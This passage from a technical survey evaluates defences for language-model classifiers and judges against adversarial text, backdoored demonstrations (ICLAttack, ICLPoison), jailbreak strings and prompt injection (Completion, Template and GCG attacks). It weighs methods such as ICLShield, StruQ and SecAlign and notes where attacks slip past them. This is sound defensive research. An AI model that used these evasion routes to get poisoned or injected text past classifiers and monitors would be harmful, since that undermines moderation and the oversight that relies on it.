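### Classifying several rewrites

One bad rewrite matters less if the classifier labels several. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, had a 7-billion-parameter language model, Stable Beluga 2, write four new versions of each text. The classifier labelled these and the original, and the defence either averaged the five sets of probabilities or took the most common label. The language model either paraphrased the text or, in the variant they call in-context rewriting, rewrote it to resemble 16 unlabelled examples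 of the kind of text the classifier handles well.

The tests used texts from unfamiliar sources, and no attacker adapted them to the classifier. The table gives accuracy on these texts for BERT, fine-tuned for each task, and for Falcon-7B, used as an ICL classifier with 16 demonstrations.

| Classifier | Task | Original only | With paraphrases | With in-context rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
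| BERT | Sentiment | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| BERT | Toxicity | 53.9% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| BERT | News topics | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Falcon-7B | Sentiment | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.8% |
| Falcon-7B | Toxicity | 59.1% | 58.9% | 58.1% |
| Falcon-7B | News topics | 25.9% | 27.5% | 27.8% |

In-context rewriting raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 4.5 points and lowered Falcon's by 0.7. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely to help people who use large language models as classifiers. But Falcon is a poor test of this, because it had hardly learned the tasks and voting cannot correct for that. It scored 25.9% on news classification, about what guessing among the four topics would give, and only 17% even on familiar toxicity data.

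A more practical objection, from the same paper, is that the rewriter was itself a better ICL classifier than Falcon on the unfamiliar texts when given the same demonstrations. It scored 50.6% on sentiment, 71.8% on toxicity and 80.5% on news. Anyone with both models would therefore get better results by having the rewriter classify the text than by having it write four versions for Falcon to classify.

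On toxicity, in-context rewriting helped BERT only with harmless comments, which is the most worrying detail for moderation. The rewrites may soften toxic comments, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test that explanation. If they do, the defence could help an attacker get a toxic comment past the classifier.

Five classifications and four rewrites per message take a lot of computation, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only the texts on which BERT was unsure. This cut the number of rewrites by an average of 58% and kept most of the gain. However, an attacker can exploit this method with a text that makes the classifier confidently wrong, because that text is never rewritten.

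Agreement between altered versions of a text can be a sign of an attack. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes STRIP, an earlier defence that alters several copies of a text and measures how much the answers vary. Unusually stable answers suggest that a trigger determines the label regardless of the rest of the text, in which case a plain vote would unanimously choose the trigger's label.

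### Randomised smoothing and what it guarantees

Randomised smoothing is a form of voting simple enough that some of its properties can be proved. The defender makes many copies of the text, masks each word independently with probability $\beta$, classifies them and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a masked copy of the original text gets the correct label, and suppose an attacker replaces $d$ words.

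With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover every replaced word. The copy is then identical to a copy of the original with the same masks, so the classifier gives the same answer. For the remaining $1-\beta^d$ of the copies, the worst case is that the classifier was right about all of them before the attack and is wrong about all of them afterwards. The probability of a correct label after the attack is therefore

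$$p_{\text{adv}} \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

Chen and colleagues show that a defender who knows only $p_A$ cannot get a better bound. If the bound is above one half, no choice of words by the attacker can change the majority label.

Take a toxic comment of 20 words, a masking rate of 0.8, and a classifier that labels 95% of the masked copies "toxic":

| Words replaced | Chance that masks cover them all | Guaranteed share of correct copies |
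| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The label is guaranteed to withstand any two replacements, but not three. In practice, a defender estimates $p_A$ from a sample of copies and has to use a cautious lower estimate. The example is also optimistic, because masking 80% of a 20-word comment leaves four words on average, and few classifiers would be right 95% of the time with so little text. Masking only a quarter of the words would keep the comment readable, but would lower the guaranteed share after one replacement to 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.

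*Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) tries to ease this conflict by having the language model repair each masked copy before classifying it, which should raise $p_A$ without any training. With Alpaca on two datasets, self-denoising outperformed earlier methods, both in the guarantee and under actual attack. According to a follow-up, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), filling in the masked words works better when few are masked. When many are, the model should delete the masks instead, because its guesses could change the meaning. The guarantee still covers only word replacements.

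Chen and colleagues calculated guarantees for language models instructed, without demonstrations, to detect harmful requests. With GPT-4o and a variant of the method that replaces words with random ones instead of masking them, they could guarantee detection against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. They achieved this by replacing the majority vote with a much lower threshold, chosen using harmless prompts. Their detector flags a request if more than about 1 in 22,000 of its altered copies is classified as harmful. In the six configurations they checked, raising the threshold to 1 in 10 reduced the average guarantee to zero. They also classified a million copies of every request, which would be impractical for any moderation service.

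#### Why added passages escape the bound

The bound compares two texts of the same length that differ in $d$ positions, whereas Fake Claim, Template and Needle all add text. A defender could imagine blank positions in the original and count each added word as a replacement, but the numbers soon become hopeless. Even for a perfect classifier, with $p_A = 1$, a majority guarantee requires $\beta^d > 0.5$. A false claim of eight words would need a masking rate above 91.7%. Needle padding of 16 ten-word texts makes $d = 160$, which gives

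$$\beta > 0.5^{1/160} \approx 0.9957.$$

At that rate, a 170-word message keeps less than one word on average, too little for any classifier to recognise a toxic comment.

Chen and colleagues did something similar for appended strings. They added padding to the end of each request and applied the random changes to everything after the first ten tokens. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the guarantee covered an average of 6.4 token replacements in that region, but they state that it does not extend to an added string of arbitrary length. When they masked everything after the first ten tokens, the guarantee became infinite, but only because the detector no longer read the rest of the request.

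A guarantee covering more added words would not always be desirable either. A few added words can change what a text means, and a classifier guaranteed to keep its original answer would then be wrong.

Smoothing may still hinder attacks it cannot formally rule out. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak tests, defences that altered the text at random had refusal rates of 62% to 88% against the attack that had defeated the perplexity filter. They warn that the randomness may have made successful strings harder to find without eliminating them. Random changes weakened protection against the readable examples, cutting Vicuna-7B's refusal rate from 66% to 30% with masking and to 16% with random replacement. This may be because the noise obscured the harmful request more than the pattern of compliance around it.

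### Committees of different models

In a committee, several models classify the unmodified text, and their majority answer becomes the label. The usual argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a larger committee is right more often if each member is right more than half the time and the members err independently. With seven such members, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time.

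Maloyan tested committees of judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. An evolutionary search for manipulative text had an attack success rate (ASR) of 73.8% against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and 19.3% against a majority vote of seven models from different families.

Maloyan notes that Condorcet's theorem does not explain this result, because it requires each judge to be right more than half the time and Gemma is not. Seven independent judges that each resisted only 26% of attacks would reach the right majority about 8% of the time, so the committee would do worse than one of them alone. Maloyan attributes the improvement to differences between the models, meaning that the other members outvoted Gemma, the most vulnerable open model. The drop of 54.5 points is thus the gain over a weak judge. A defender also needs to know whether the committee beats its most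 robust member, which would take a fraction of the compute to run.

It is also doubtful that the models' errors are independent, since Maloyan found that up to 62.6% of attacks carried over from one open model to another. Attacks on ICL classifiers vary in how well they transfer. On toxic comments, Fake Claim did far less damage to DeepSeek V3.1 than to Llama 3.1 8B, so a committee made up mostly of models like DeepSeek could correct Llama's mistakes, although DeepSeek alone would do as well. The Template attack defeated both models, and if it affected the other members in the same way, nearly all of them would vote for the wrong label.

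## Adding clean demonstrations to counter poisoned ones

Filtering, paraphrasing and voting mostly act on the test text, but when an attacker controls some of the demonstrations, the classifier learns a wrong rule from the prompt itself. The poisoned demonstrations in ICLAttack, a backdoor attack by Zhao and colleagues, are hard to find because their labels are correct and the trigger can be an ordinary sentence.

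Ren and colleagues therefore keep the existing demonstrations and add clean ones. They present this defence, ICLShield, for settings where people do not fully control the demonstrations, such as shared prompt templates. A defender who can delete demonstrations could more simply discard the suspect ones and use only trusted examples. Ren and colleagues do not report how a classifier does with the trusted examples alone, so it is unclear whether keeping the suspect ones has any benefit.

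### Two rules from one set of demonstrations

ICLShield starts from what Ren and colleagues call the dual-learning hypothesis. From a poisoned set of demonstrations $S$, the model infers both the real task, $\theta_1$ (such as "label the sentiment"), and the backdoor task, $\theta_2$ ("answer 'negative' when the trigger appears"). For a test text $\hat{x}$ that contains the trigger, the probability of an answer $y$ is a weighted mixture of the two:

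$$P(y \mid S, \hat{x}) = P(y \mid \hat{x}, \theta_1)\,P(\theta_1 \mid S, \hat{x}) + P(y \mid \hat{x}, \theta_2)\,P(\theta_2 \mid S, \hat{x}).$$

Suppose the first rule always gives the correct label and the second always gives the attacker's. The attack then succeeds with a probability equal to the weight on $\theta_2$. Ren and colleagues derive an upper bound on this probability that depends only on the demonstrations:

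$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le \frac{1}{R+1}, \qquad R = \frac{P(\theta_1 \mid S)}{P(\theta_2 \mid S)}.$$

They call $R$ the concept preference ratio. With $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations, Bayes' theorem splits it into three factors:

$$R = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y_t \mid \hat{x}, \theta_1)}{P(y_t \mid \hat{x}, \theta_2)}\right)^{m} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y_{gt} \mid x, \theta_1)}{P(y_{gt} \mid x, \theta_2)}\right)^{n}.$$

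Here $y_t$ is the attacker's label, $y_{gt}$ is the correct label, and $x$ is a clean text. The first factor depends on the task and the attack scenario, and the second depends on the poisoned examples. The defender can change only the third, by adding clean examples that are more probable under the real task than under the backdoor task.

As an invented example, let the ratio start at 1 and let each clean example multiply it by 1.5.

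| Clean examples added | Ratio | Bound on attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 11.39 | 0.08 |

Countering a stronger attack takes more clean demonstrations. If the bound starts at 0.95, six demonstrations lower it only to 0.63, and it takes 14 to bring it below 0.08.

### Gaps in the argument

Besides the two perfectly followed rules, the derivation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent of each other given the rule, and that the trigger does not affect how the model performs the real task. As evidence for the two rules, Ren and colleagues showed that OPT-1.3B's output probabilities were similar whether it was given poisoned demonstrations or written instructions stating each rule. This shows that the instructions can imitate the effect of the demonstrations, but not that the model holds two separate rules.

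The proof also uses an average over test texts to bound the attack's success on each one. If the backdoor rule has weights of 0.05 and 0.95 on two equally common texts, both rules have an average weight of 0.5. The ratio is then 1 and the bound is 0.5, but the attack succeeds on the second text with a probability of 0.95. The proof treats the two rules' weights as independent, although they must add up to 1. It also assumes that the test text is independent of the demonstrations, but the attacker puts the same trigger in both.

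A more basic problem is that clean examples raise the ratio through the third factor only if the backdoor rule predicts their labels worse than the real task does. A well-made backdoor leaves clean texts correctly labelled, so the third factor is 1 and adding clean examples doesn't change the ratio. The second factor is also about 1 for ICLAttack, because its poisoned demonstrations have correct labels and are about equally probable under both rules. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the attack works.

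The theory is therefore better read as a motivation for ICLShield than as a guarantee.

### Choosing the examples

To add $k$ examples, ICLShield selects half by similarity and half by confidence:

1. Compute an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, for the poisoned demonstrations and for every clean example in the pool. Take the $k/2$ examples closest to the demonstrations.
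2. Classify every example in the pool with the poisoned prompt. Take the $k/2$ examples whose correct label gets the highest probability.
3. Add both groups to the prompt.

Selecting by similarity is meant to find clean examples that resemble the trigger. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they use the poisoned demonstrations as a substitute. A clean text that looks like the trigger but has a different label is direct evidence against the backdoor rule, which would avoid the difficulty with the third factor. Selecting by confidence is meant to find examples that fit the real task well.

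Adding clean examples matters more than selecting them by similarity or confidence. On GPT-NEO-1.3B and SST-2, the attack success rate was 92.2% without a defence and 36.0% with ICLShield, which uses both criteria. Selecting by similarity alone gave 43.9%, and by confidence alone 38.5%. Ren and colleagues report that random selection was 9.2 points worse than ICLShield, which implies a rate of about 45.2%. Random examples therefore achieved about 47 of the 56 points of reduction, without any computation to select them. The benefit of adding more examples levelled off after six, the number Ren and colleagues recommend.

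Selecting the examples requires embeddings and output probabilities, which the makers of closed models often withhold. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Ren and colleagues used examples they had selected on open models.

### Attack success and accuracy together

The table shows some of the results against ICLAttack, with the undefended figure first in each pair.

| Model | Dataset | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
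| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | SST-2 | 93.3 → 33.1 | 92.6 → 93.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 47.6 → 17.2 | 94.7 → 94.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | SST-2 | 99.5 → 38.4 | 90.0 → 85.8 |
| OPT-13B | SST-2 | 93.2 → 36.4 | 93.5 → 84.5 |
| OPT-66B | SST-2 | 100.0 → 76.4 | 87.6 → 68.6 |
| GPT-NEO-1.3B | AG's News | 94.8 → 15.2 | 69.3 → 58.6 |
| GPT-NEO-2.7B | AG's News | 97.0 → 9.3 | 69.3 → 53.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | AG's News | 26.3 → 6.8 | 75.0 → 69.5 |
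| GPT-NeoX-20B | AG's News | 20.4 → 9.3 | 69.1 → 51.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | AG's News | 5.6 → 0.3 | 91.1 → 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | AG's News | 11.8 → 2.3 | 89.5 → 88.9 |

The defence worked best on the two Llama models, where it greatly reduced ASR with almost no loss of accuracy. On OPT-66B, the worst case, three in four attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell by 19 points. With GPT-NeoX-20B on AG's News, the defence lowered ASR by 11.1 points but accuracy by 17.2, a poor trade-off unless attacks are very common.

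Some of the reduction on AG's News may come from a general shift away from the attacker's label. With ICLShield, GPT-NeoX-20B mislabels 48.1% of clean texts. If these mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong labels, about 16% of texts from the other classes would get the attacker's label without any trigger, but only 9.3% get it with the trigger. GPT-J-6B and GPT-NEO-2.7B show the same pattern. ICLShield does not balance the labels of the six examples it adds, so they could cause such a shift if most of them carry other labels. Ren and colleagues do not report which labels the added examples had.

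ICLShield's headline result is an average ASR reduction of 29.14 points, compared with 3.47 for ONION, which deletes out-of-place words, and 3.06 for back-translation. These averages mix classification with text generation and reasoning, and they seem to include response rates measured without any trigger. On the eight classification results for the GPT-NEO, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models alone, the average reduction is 47.8 points for ICLShield, 10.5 for ONION and 15.9 for back-translation. ICLShield's lead is therefore a factor of three to five on these results, instead of nearly ten. On AG's News, back-translation lowered GPT-NEO-1.3B's ASR from 94.8% to 43.5% and reduced accuracy by only half a point. ICLShield lowered the ASR further, to 15.2%, but reduced accuracy by 10.7 points.

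In some cases, Ren and colleagues may also have tested the defence against a weaker version of the attack. Without the defence, they measured an ASR of 26.3% for GPT-J-6B on AG's News, where Zhao and colleagues report 94% or more for their attack. For GPT-NEO-2.7B on SST-2, they measured 33.7%, where Zhao and colleagues report at least 97%. Ren and colleagues do not explain the gap.

The defence could help GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o only a little, because their undefended ASR was already between 5.6% and 11.8% on the two datasets, and part of that is probably ordinary error. The reported 84.85% reduction on AG's News is relative and amounts to 7.4 points. The defence lowered these models' accuracy by at most 2 points.

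### Clean demonstrations against backdoors in the weights

Researchers had already used clean demonstrations against a related attack, in which poisoned training data puts a backdoor in the model's weights. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B on data that was 10% poisoned, then put five clean demonstrations per label before each test text. The defender needs no access to the model's weights and supplies all the demonstrations, so the prompt contains no poisoned ones.

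Mo and colleagues chose the demonstrations at random, by similarity to the test text, or at random with a ChatGPT-written explanation of each label. They used four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. The table averages their results over all four.

| Defence | ASR, film reviews (SST-2) | ASR, emotions in tweets | ASR, question types (TREC) | Clean accuracy, all three |
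| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.8% | 59.3% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| ONION | 75.8% | 65.8% | 58.5% | 77.4% |
| Back-translation | 36.0% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 90.2% |
| Random demonstrations | 42.7% | 16.5% | 11.9% | 88.2% |
| Similar demonstrations | 49.3% | 15.0% | 15.1% | 87.7% |
| Demonstrations with explanations | 32.8% | 14.7% | 3.1% | 87.4% |

Explanations helped on every dataset, but choosing similar examples was slightly worse on average than choosing at random. The defence worked least well on SST-2, where back-translation beat random demonstrations. This may be partly because SST-2 had the fewest demonstrations. At five per label, it had 10, compared with 20 for tweets and 30 for TREC. Most of the loss of accuracy was on tweets and TREC. Demonstrations with explanations lowered accuracy by about 6 points on tweets and 8 on TREC but raised it slightly on SST-2, where random demonstrations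 lowered it by about 1 point and similar ones by about 2.

#### Was ICLShield the first defence?

Zhao and colleagues tested Mo and colleagues' clean demonstrations against ICLAttack in the paper that introduced the attack, before Ren and colleagues called ICLShield the first defence against backdoor attacks on ICL. On five OPT models, the demonstrations lowered the average ASR from 94.3% to 83.7% and raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points. Over half of the improvement came from the largest model. When the trigger was an unusual prompt format, the ASR fell from 96.0% to 91.8%. Zhao and colleagues also tested instructions meant to remove bias, but the ASR of the trigger sentence stayed at about 94%.

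*Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation* (2024) also proposes this idea, using two clean demonstrations to correct a model that an attacker poisoned during instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Neither adding clean demonstrations nor testing them against poisoned ones was therefore new in 2025. ICLShield may still be the first defence designed for this attack, with its own theory and selection rule.

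ICLShield also lowered ASR much more than the earlier attempt by Mo and colleagues. On OPT-6.7B, both papers report an undefended ASR of 99.8%. Mo and colleagues' demonstrations lowered it to 99.2%, while ICLShield lowered it to 30.4% but reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. On OPT-13B, ASR rose from 93.2% to 94.8% with Mo and colleagues' demonstrations and fell to 36.4% with ICLShield.

The selection rule is unlikely to explain such a gap, because random examples did well in Ren and colleagues' test. The number of added examples or their place in the prompt could. Ren and colleagues state that the older defence works poorly against ICL backdoors, but they did not run it and compare ICLShield only with ONION and back-translation.

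### Where to put the clean examples

In practice, the order of the demonstrations can decide whether the defence works, even though order does not affect the ratio, whose formula multiplies one factor per demonstration. Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, studied an attack that appends a few optimised words to each demonstration so that the model answers "positive" whatever the test text contains. The attack needs no trigger in the test text, so it is not a backdoor. As a defence, they added a few clean demonstrations, such as two, either before or after the attacked ones.

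Across four models and two sets of film reviews, classifiers correctly labelled an average of 89.5% of negative reviews with only clean demonstrations and 10.7% under attack. Adding clean demonstrations before the poisoned ones raised accuracy under attack to 64.5%, while adding them after the poisoned ones raised it only to 28.1%. The ONION defence reached 30.5%. In two cases with Vicuna-7B, placing clean demonstrations last did not help at all.

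On jailbreaks, the order had the opposite effect. With four attacked demonstrations, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 98.9% of harmful requests. Adding clean examples lowered this rate to 93.6% when they were placed at the beginning and to 8.6% when they were placed just before the request. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why the better position differs between the two tasks. A defender would have to test both positions on their own classifier, and it is uncertain how much of ICLShield's effect depends on the position that Ren and colleagues chose.

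This work dates from 2023, but the current version includes tests on Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024. The defence may therefore be a later addition, so the 2023 date doesn't establish who was first either.

### Selection by influence

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, consider a defender who has no clean examples of the task at all, only a pool of examples from other tasks. They choose among these with influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on a text $v$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more:

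$$I(z, v) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(v)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of error, $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is how the loss changes with the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. An example is useful if it lowers the loss on $v$. Computing this for a large language model takes a lot of compute, so Askari and colleagues fine-tune RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on the pool and use it to calculate the influences. To choose examples for the prompt, they first narrow the pool by text similarity to twice the number needed, then select from those by influence. The formula assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, but Askari and colleagues justify using it by the results.

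They tested the method with Llama 3 8B on two backdoor attacks on SST-2. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% without a defence, 69.4% with five clean SST-2 demonstrations and 58.2% with influence-selected demonstrations from other tasks. When the trigger was the text's style, the rates were 98.7%, 32.0% and 10.9%. The paper reports an average reduction of 32.89%, which seems to be relative to the ASR with SST-2 demonstrations, though the figures in its table give 31.9% on that basis. Compared with no defence, the influence-selected demonstrations lowered the average ASR by about 65 percentage points.

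Surprisingly, examples from other tasks protect a sentiment classifier better than examples of sentiment. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for this test, which is a serious omission because unrelated demonstrations could reduce successful attacks partly by making the model worse at the task. An invalid label, or a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wants, doesn't count as a successful attack.

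### Defences tried against ICLPoison

ICLPoison, which makes small changes to stored examples, has no trigger and lowers accuracy across all texts. The ICLPoison paper by He and colleagues considers two defences for Llama-2-7B, a perplexity filter and paraphrasing by GPT-4, but it reports only perplexity scores for the filter, not results from running one. On SST-2, the average score was 5.5 for clean examples, 6.7 after synonym changes and 7.8 after words were added at the end. The gap between clean examples and those with synonym changes is about as large as the reported spread for clean examples, so a filter strict enough to catch the synonym changes would probably reject many clean examples too.

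Paraphrasing worked better. The table gives accuracy averaged over five datasets, with all examples in the pool poisoned.

| Examples in the pool | Accuracy without paraphrasing | Accuracy with paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| Synonym changes | 16.1% | 40.4% |
| Character changes | 21.9% | 50.0% |
| Words added at the end | 15.2% | 65.0% |

Paraphrasing removes irrelevant words at the end of a text but tends to keep the meaning of a substituted synonym. On SST-2, accuracy with synonym changes recovered to only 52.1%, about the same as guessing. Paraphrasing still suits demonstrations better than test texts, because the defender rewrites each stored example once instead of rewriting every incoming message, and a person can check the result.

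The ICLPoison study does not test added clean demonstrations as a defence, but its tests of partial poisoning give a hint. With 10% of the pool poisoned, accuracy on SST-2 fell by over 7 points, and with 20% by about 15, compared with a fall of about 60 to 70 points when the whole pool was poisoned. Each prompt had five randomly chosen demonstrations. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

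$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

so the affected prompts lost about 17 points on average, if the others lost nothing. Clean neighbours evidently weaken the attack but do not cancel it.

### What the defender has to trust

Clean demonstrations are a fairly general defence against poisoned ones. Unlike demonstrations that show a particular attack, they don't need rewriting when the attacker switches to another trigger. ICLShield also had some effect on BadChain, an attack that inserts a false step into worked solutions. On a set of arithmetic problems, the share of responses containing the false step fell from 86.3% to 14.9% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 98.3% to 64.3% on Llama-3-8B. The method helps less against an attacker who changes only the test text, because the demonstrations are already clean.

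The defender doesn't need to know about the attack, but does need a pool of examples that no attacker has touched. Checking the labels isn't enough. Mo and colleagues count an example as clean if its label is correct, even if it contains a trigger. That is reasonable when the backdoor is in the weights, since a trigger with a correct label can help break the association. But the poisoned demonstrations in ICLAttack also have correct labels, so they would pass the same check. If a few got into the pool, ICLShield's similarity rule would favour them, because it selects the examples closest to the poisoned demonstrations.

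Influence functions can help find ordinary labelling errors. When Askari and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in SST-2, at least 90 of the 100 examples that their method ranked as most suspect were mislabelled. On QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, one version of the method found only 54. However, searching for wrong labels does little to catch poisoned examples that are correctly labelled.

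A small pool of examples written from scratch by someone the defender trusts would avoid the problem. ICLShield adds only six examples, and Mo and colleagues drew their demonstrations, which included explanations, from 15 examples per label.

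## Training the model to resist adversarial text

Clean demonstrations protect only the classifier whose prompt contains them. A defender who can change the model's weights can instead train the model once to be more resistant, then prompt it to act as many different classifiers without adding anything to each query. Part of ICL's appeal is that it needs no training, and this defense gives that up. It is also unavailable to people who use a hosted model with private weights.

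### Separating instructions from data

Several defences train the model to treat part of its input as data, never as instructions. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is designed to defend against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in the data.

StruQ consists of a front end, which assembles the prompt, and a specially trained model. The front end marks the trusted instruction, the untrusted data and the start of the response with tokens (units of text) reserved for this purpose. To prevent an attacker from inserting these tokens, it deletes anything in the data that would turn into one. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can join the halves of another.

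The training examples come from an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, in which each example has an instruction, usually some data, and a good response:

- Half of the examples stay as they are.
- A quarter get a second instruction, taken from another example, at the end of the data.
- A quarter get a false response to the real instruction, followed by a second instruction, with made-up separators around both.

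The correct output is always the response to the original instruction, so nobody has to write malicious text. Training minimises $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, where $x$ is the attacked input and $y_w$ is the correct output.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, add the response that the model should avoid, $y_l$, which answers the injected instruction. Divide the good response's probability under the model in training by its probability before training, and let $r_w$ be the natural logarithm of the result. Let $r_l$ be the same quantity for the bad response. Training then minimises

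$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,(r_w - r_l)}\right),$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.1. At the start $r_w$ and $r_l$ are both 0 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If training makes the good response $e^{2}$ times as probable and the bad one $e^{30}$ times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.04.

Penalising the bad response matters because a language model can give so many responses that making a good one more probable does little to make the bad one less probable. But with only two labels, making "toxic" more probable makes "harmless" less probable. Chen and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general, which suggests that SecAlign's advantage over StruQ may be smaller for classification.

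#### A shortcut in the training data

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign can make a larger model much less useful on harder tasks, although the method had previously seemed to reduce usefulness very little. SecAlign lowered the share of office tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed with software tools from 59.8% to 6.2%. Every training injection had come at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, even when that was the user's request.

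Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning, and uses the model's own earlier responses as training examples. The model then completed 84.5% of the tasks. (Chen and colleagues cannot fully explain why it did better than the undefended model, and the gain did not appear on other models.)

The shortcut also affected learning from demonstrations. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test given with five demonstrations in the prompt, the undefended model scored 67.7% and Meta-SecAlign scored 67.6%. When all of Meta-SecAlign's training injections came at the end, it scored only 59.9%. A model trained to resist injections can therefore still use demonstrations, at least when nobody is attacking it.

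The table gives success rates for the strongest optimised attacks in each comparison. In the last two rows, the attack is GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a string of odd characters that makes the model follow the injected instruction. A dash means the comparison did not include that defence.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% | – |
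| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.0% | – | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98.1% | – | 53.8% | 47.1% |

On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, hand-written injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against StruQ, and 0.5% of the time against both SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign on the 70-billion-parameter model. GCG requires access to the weights, so it mainly threatens sites that use a model anybody can download. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections in long documents, describes the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model as widely regarded as the state of the art.

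### Text that imitates a template

StruQ was also tested against the Completion attack, which closely resembles the Template attack. The attacker puts a fake response in the data, to suggest that the model has finished its task, and then adds a new instruction. This worked 96% of the time against an undefended Llama-7B, whether the attacker used the application's own separators or the best near-copies of them. StruQ reduced these rates to 0% and 1%, respectively. Its front end does not delete near-copies, so most of the second reduction must come from the training. Random separators also kept the attacker from copying the real ones, but without training they stopped no Template attacks.

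But after the false response, a Completion attack adds a new instruction, as does every attacked example in StruQ's training data. A Template attack instead adds another text to label under the defender's original instruction. There is no new instruction for a model trained to disregard instructions in the data to reject, so it may continue the sequence of texts and labels. Genuine demonstrations make that sequence more prominent, but StruQ's tests used prompts with an instruction and no demonstrations.

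It is also unclear how a defender should format the demonstrations. If they go in the trusted part with ordinary separators, they will look different from the test text, and this mismatch may have contributed to the accuracy lost with random tags. Putting reserved tokens around every demonstration would avoid the mismatch, but the model was not trained on that format, and the SecAlign paper warns that performance can drop unpredictably when the format changes.

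Fake Claim and Needle would probably escape this training, as they escape marked boundaries, because they usually contain no instructions to ignore.

The main experiments on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign do not include attacks on classifiers that use demonstrations, so they do not measure how much the training would help such a classifier. A defender could train for this case directly by putting demonstrations in the trusted part of the input and an attacked text in the untrusted part, with the correct label as $y_w$ and the attacker's label as $y_l$. If the training examples covered many classification tasks, the resistance might carry over to new tasks, though probably only for the kinds of attack in the training data.

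#### Ignoring an instruction without ignoring the text

A toxicity classifier has to process instructions in the text without following them, because abuse often takes the form of an instruction, such as telling somebody to leave a forum. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that StruQ, SecAlign and similar defences train the model to ignore instructions in the data, but not to keep processing them when the task requires it. It reports that further training a SecAlign model on 754 cases of counting, extraction and translation improved its processing of such instructions and preserved security.

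Meta-SecAlign may already be better in this respect. When asked to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out, the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model. But *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) links this general kind of training to shortcuts, worse results on harmless inputs, and false refusals, which count as errors for a classifier.

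### When the attacker wants another permitted label

In SecAlign's training examples, the attacker's answer is easy to recognise as wrong. *LocalAlign* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a model that must read a weather forecast and answer "true" or "false". The injected instruction is to multiply a number, and the bad response is "98". The attacker's answer would be harder to recognise if the attacker wanted "false" instead of "true", because both answers fit the task.

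Gong and colleagues support this with a correlation of −0.22 between the attacker's answer's distance from the correct one and the probability a SecAlign model assigns to it. This correlation is weak, as distance explains only about 5% of the variation. Their attack results are more convincing. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, hand-written injections whose target answers were closer to the correct ones succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, and the rate was 56.0% when the attacker adapted to the defence. LocalAlign reduced these rates to 7.0% and 9.0%.

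The model first goes through SecAlign-style training. For each example, a language model then writes an instruction whose answer is wrong but close to the correct one. Finally, the model trains on these examples, giving more weight to those with the closest wrong answers. The trained model's usefulness stayed within 2% of Meta-SecAlign's.

An attacker of a classifier always wants a close answer, namely one of the other labels. Meta-SecAlign's 45.0% on Qasper is therefore probably a better guide to how a separation defence would do on a classifier than its 0.5% on AlpacaFarm.

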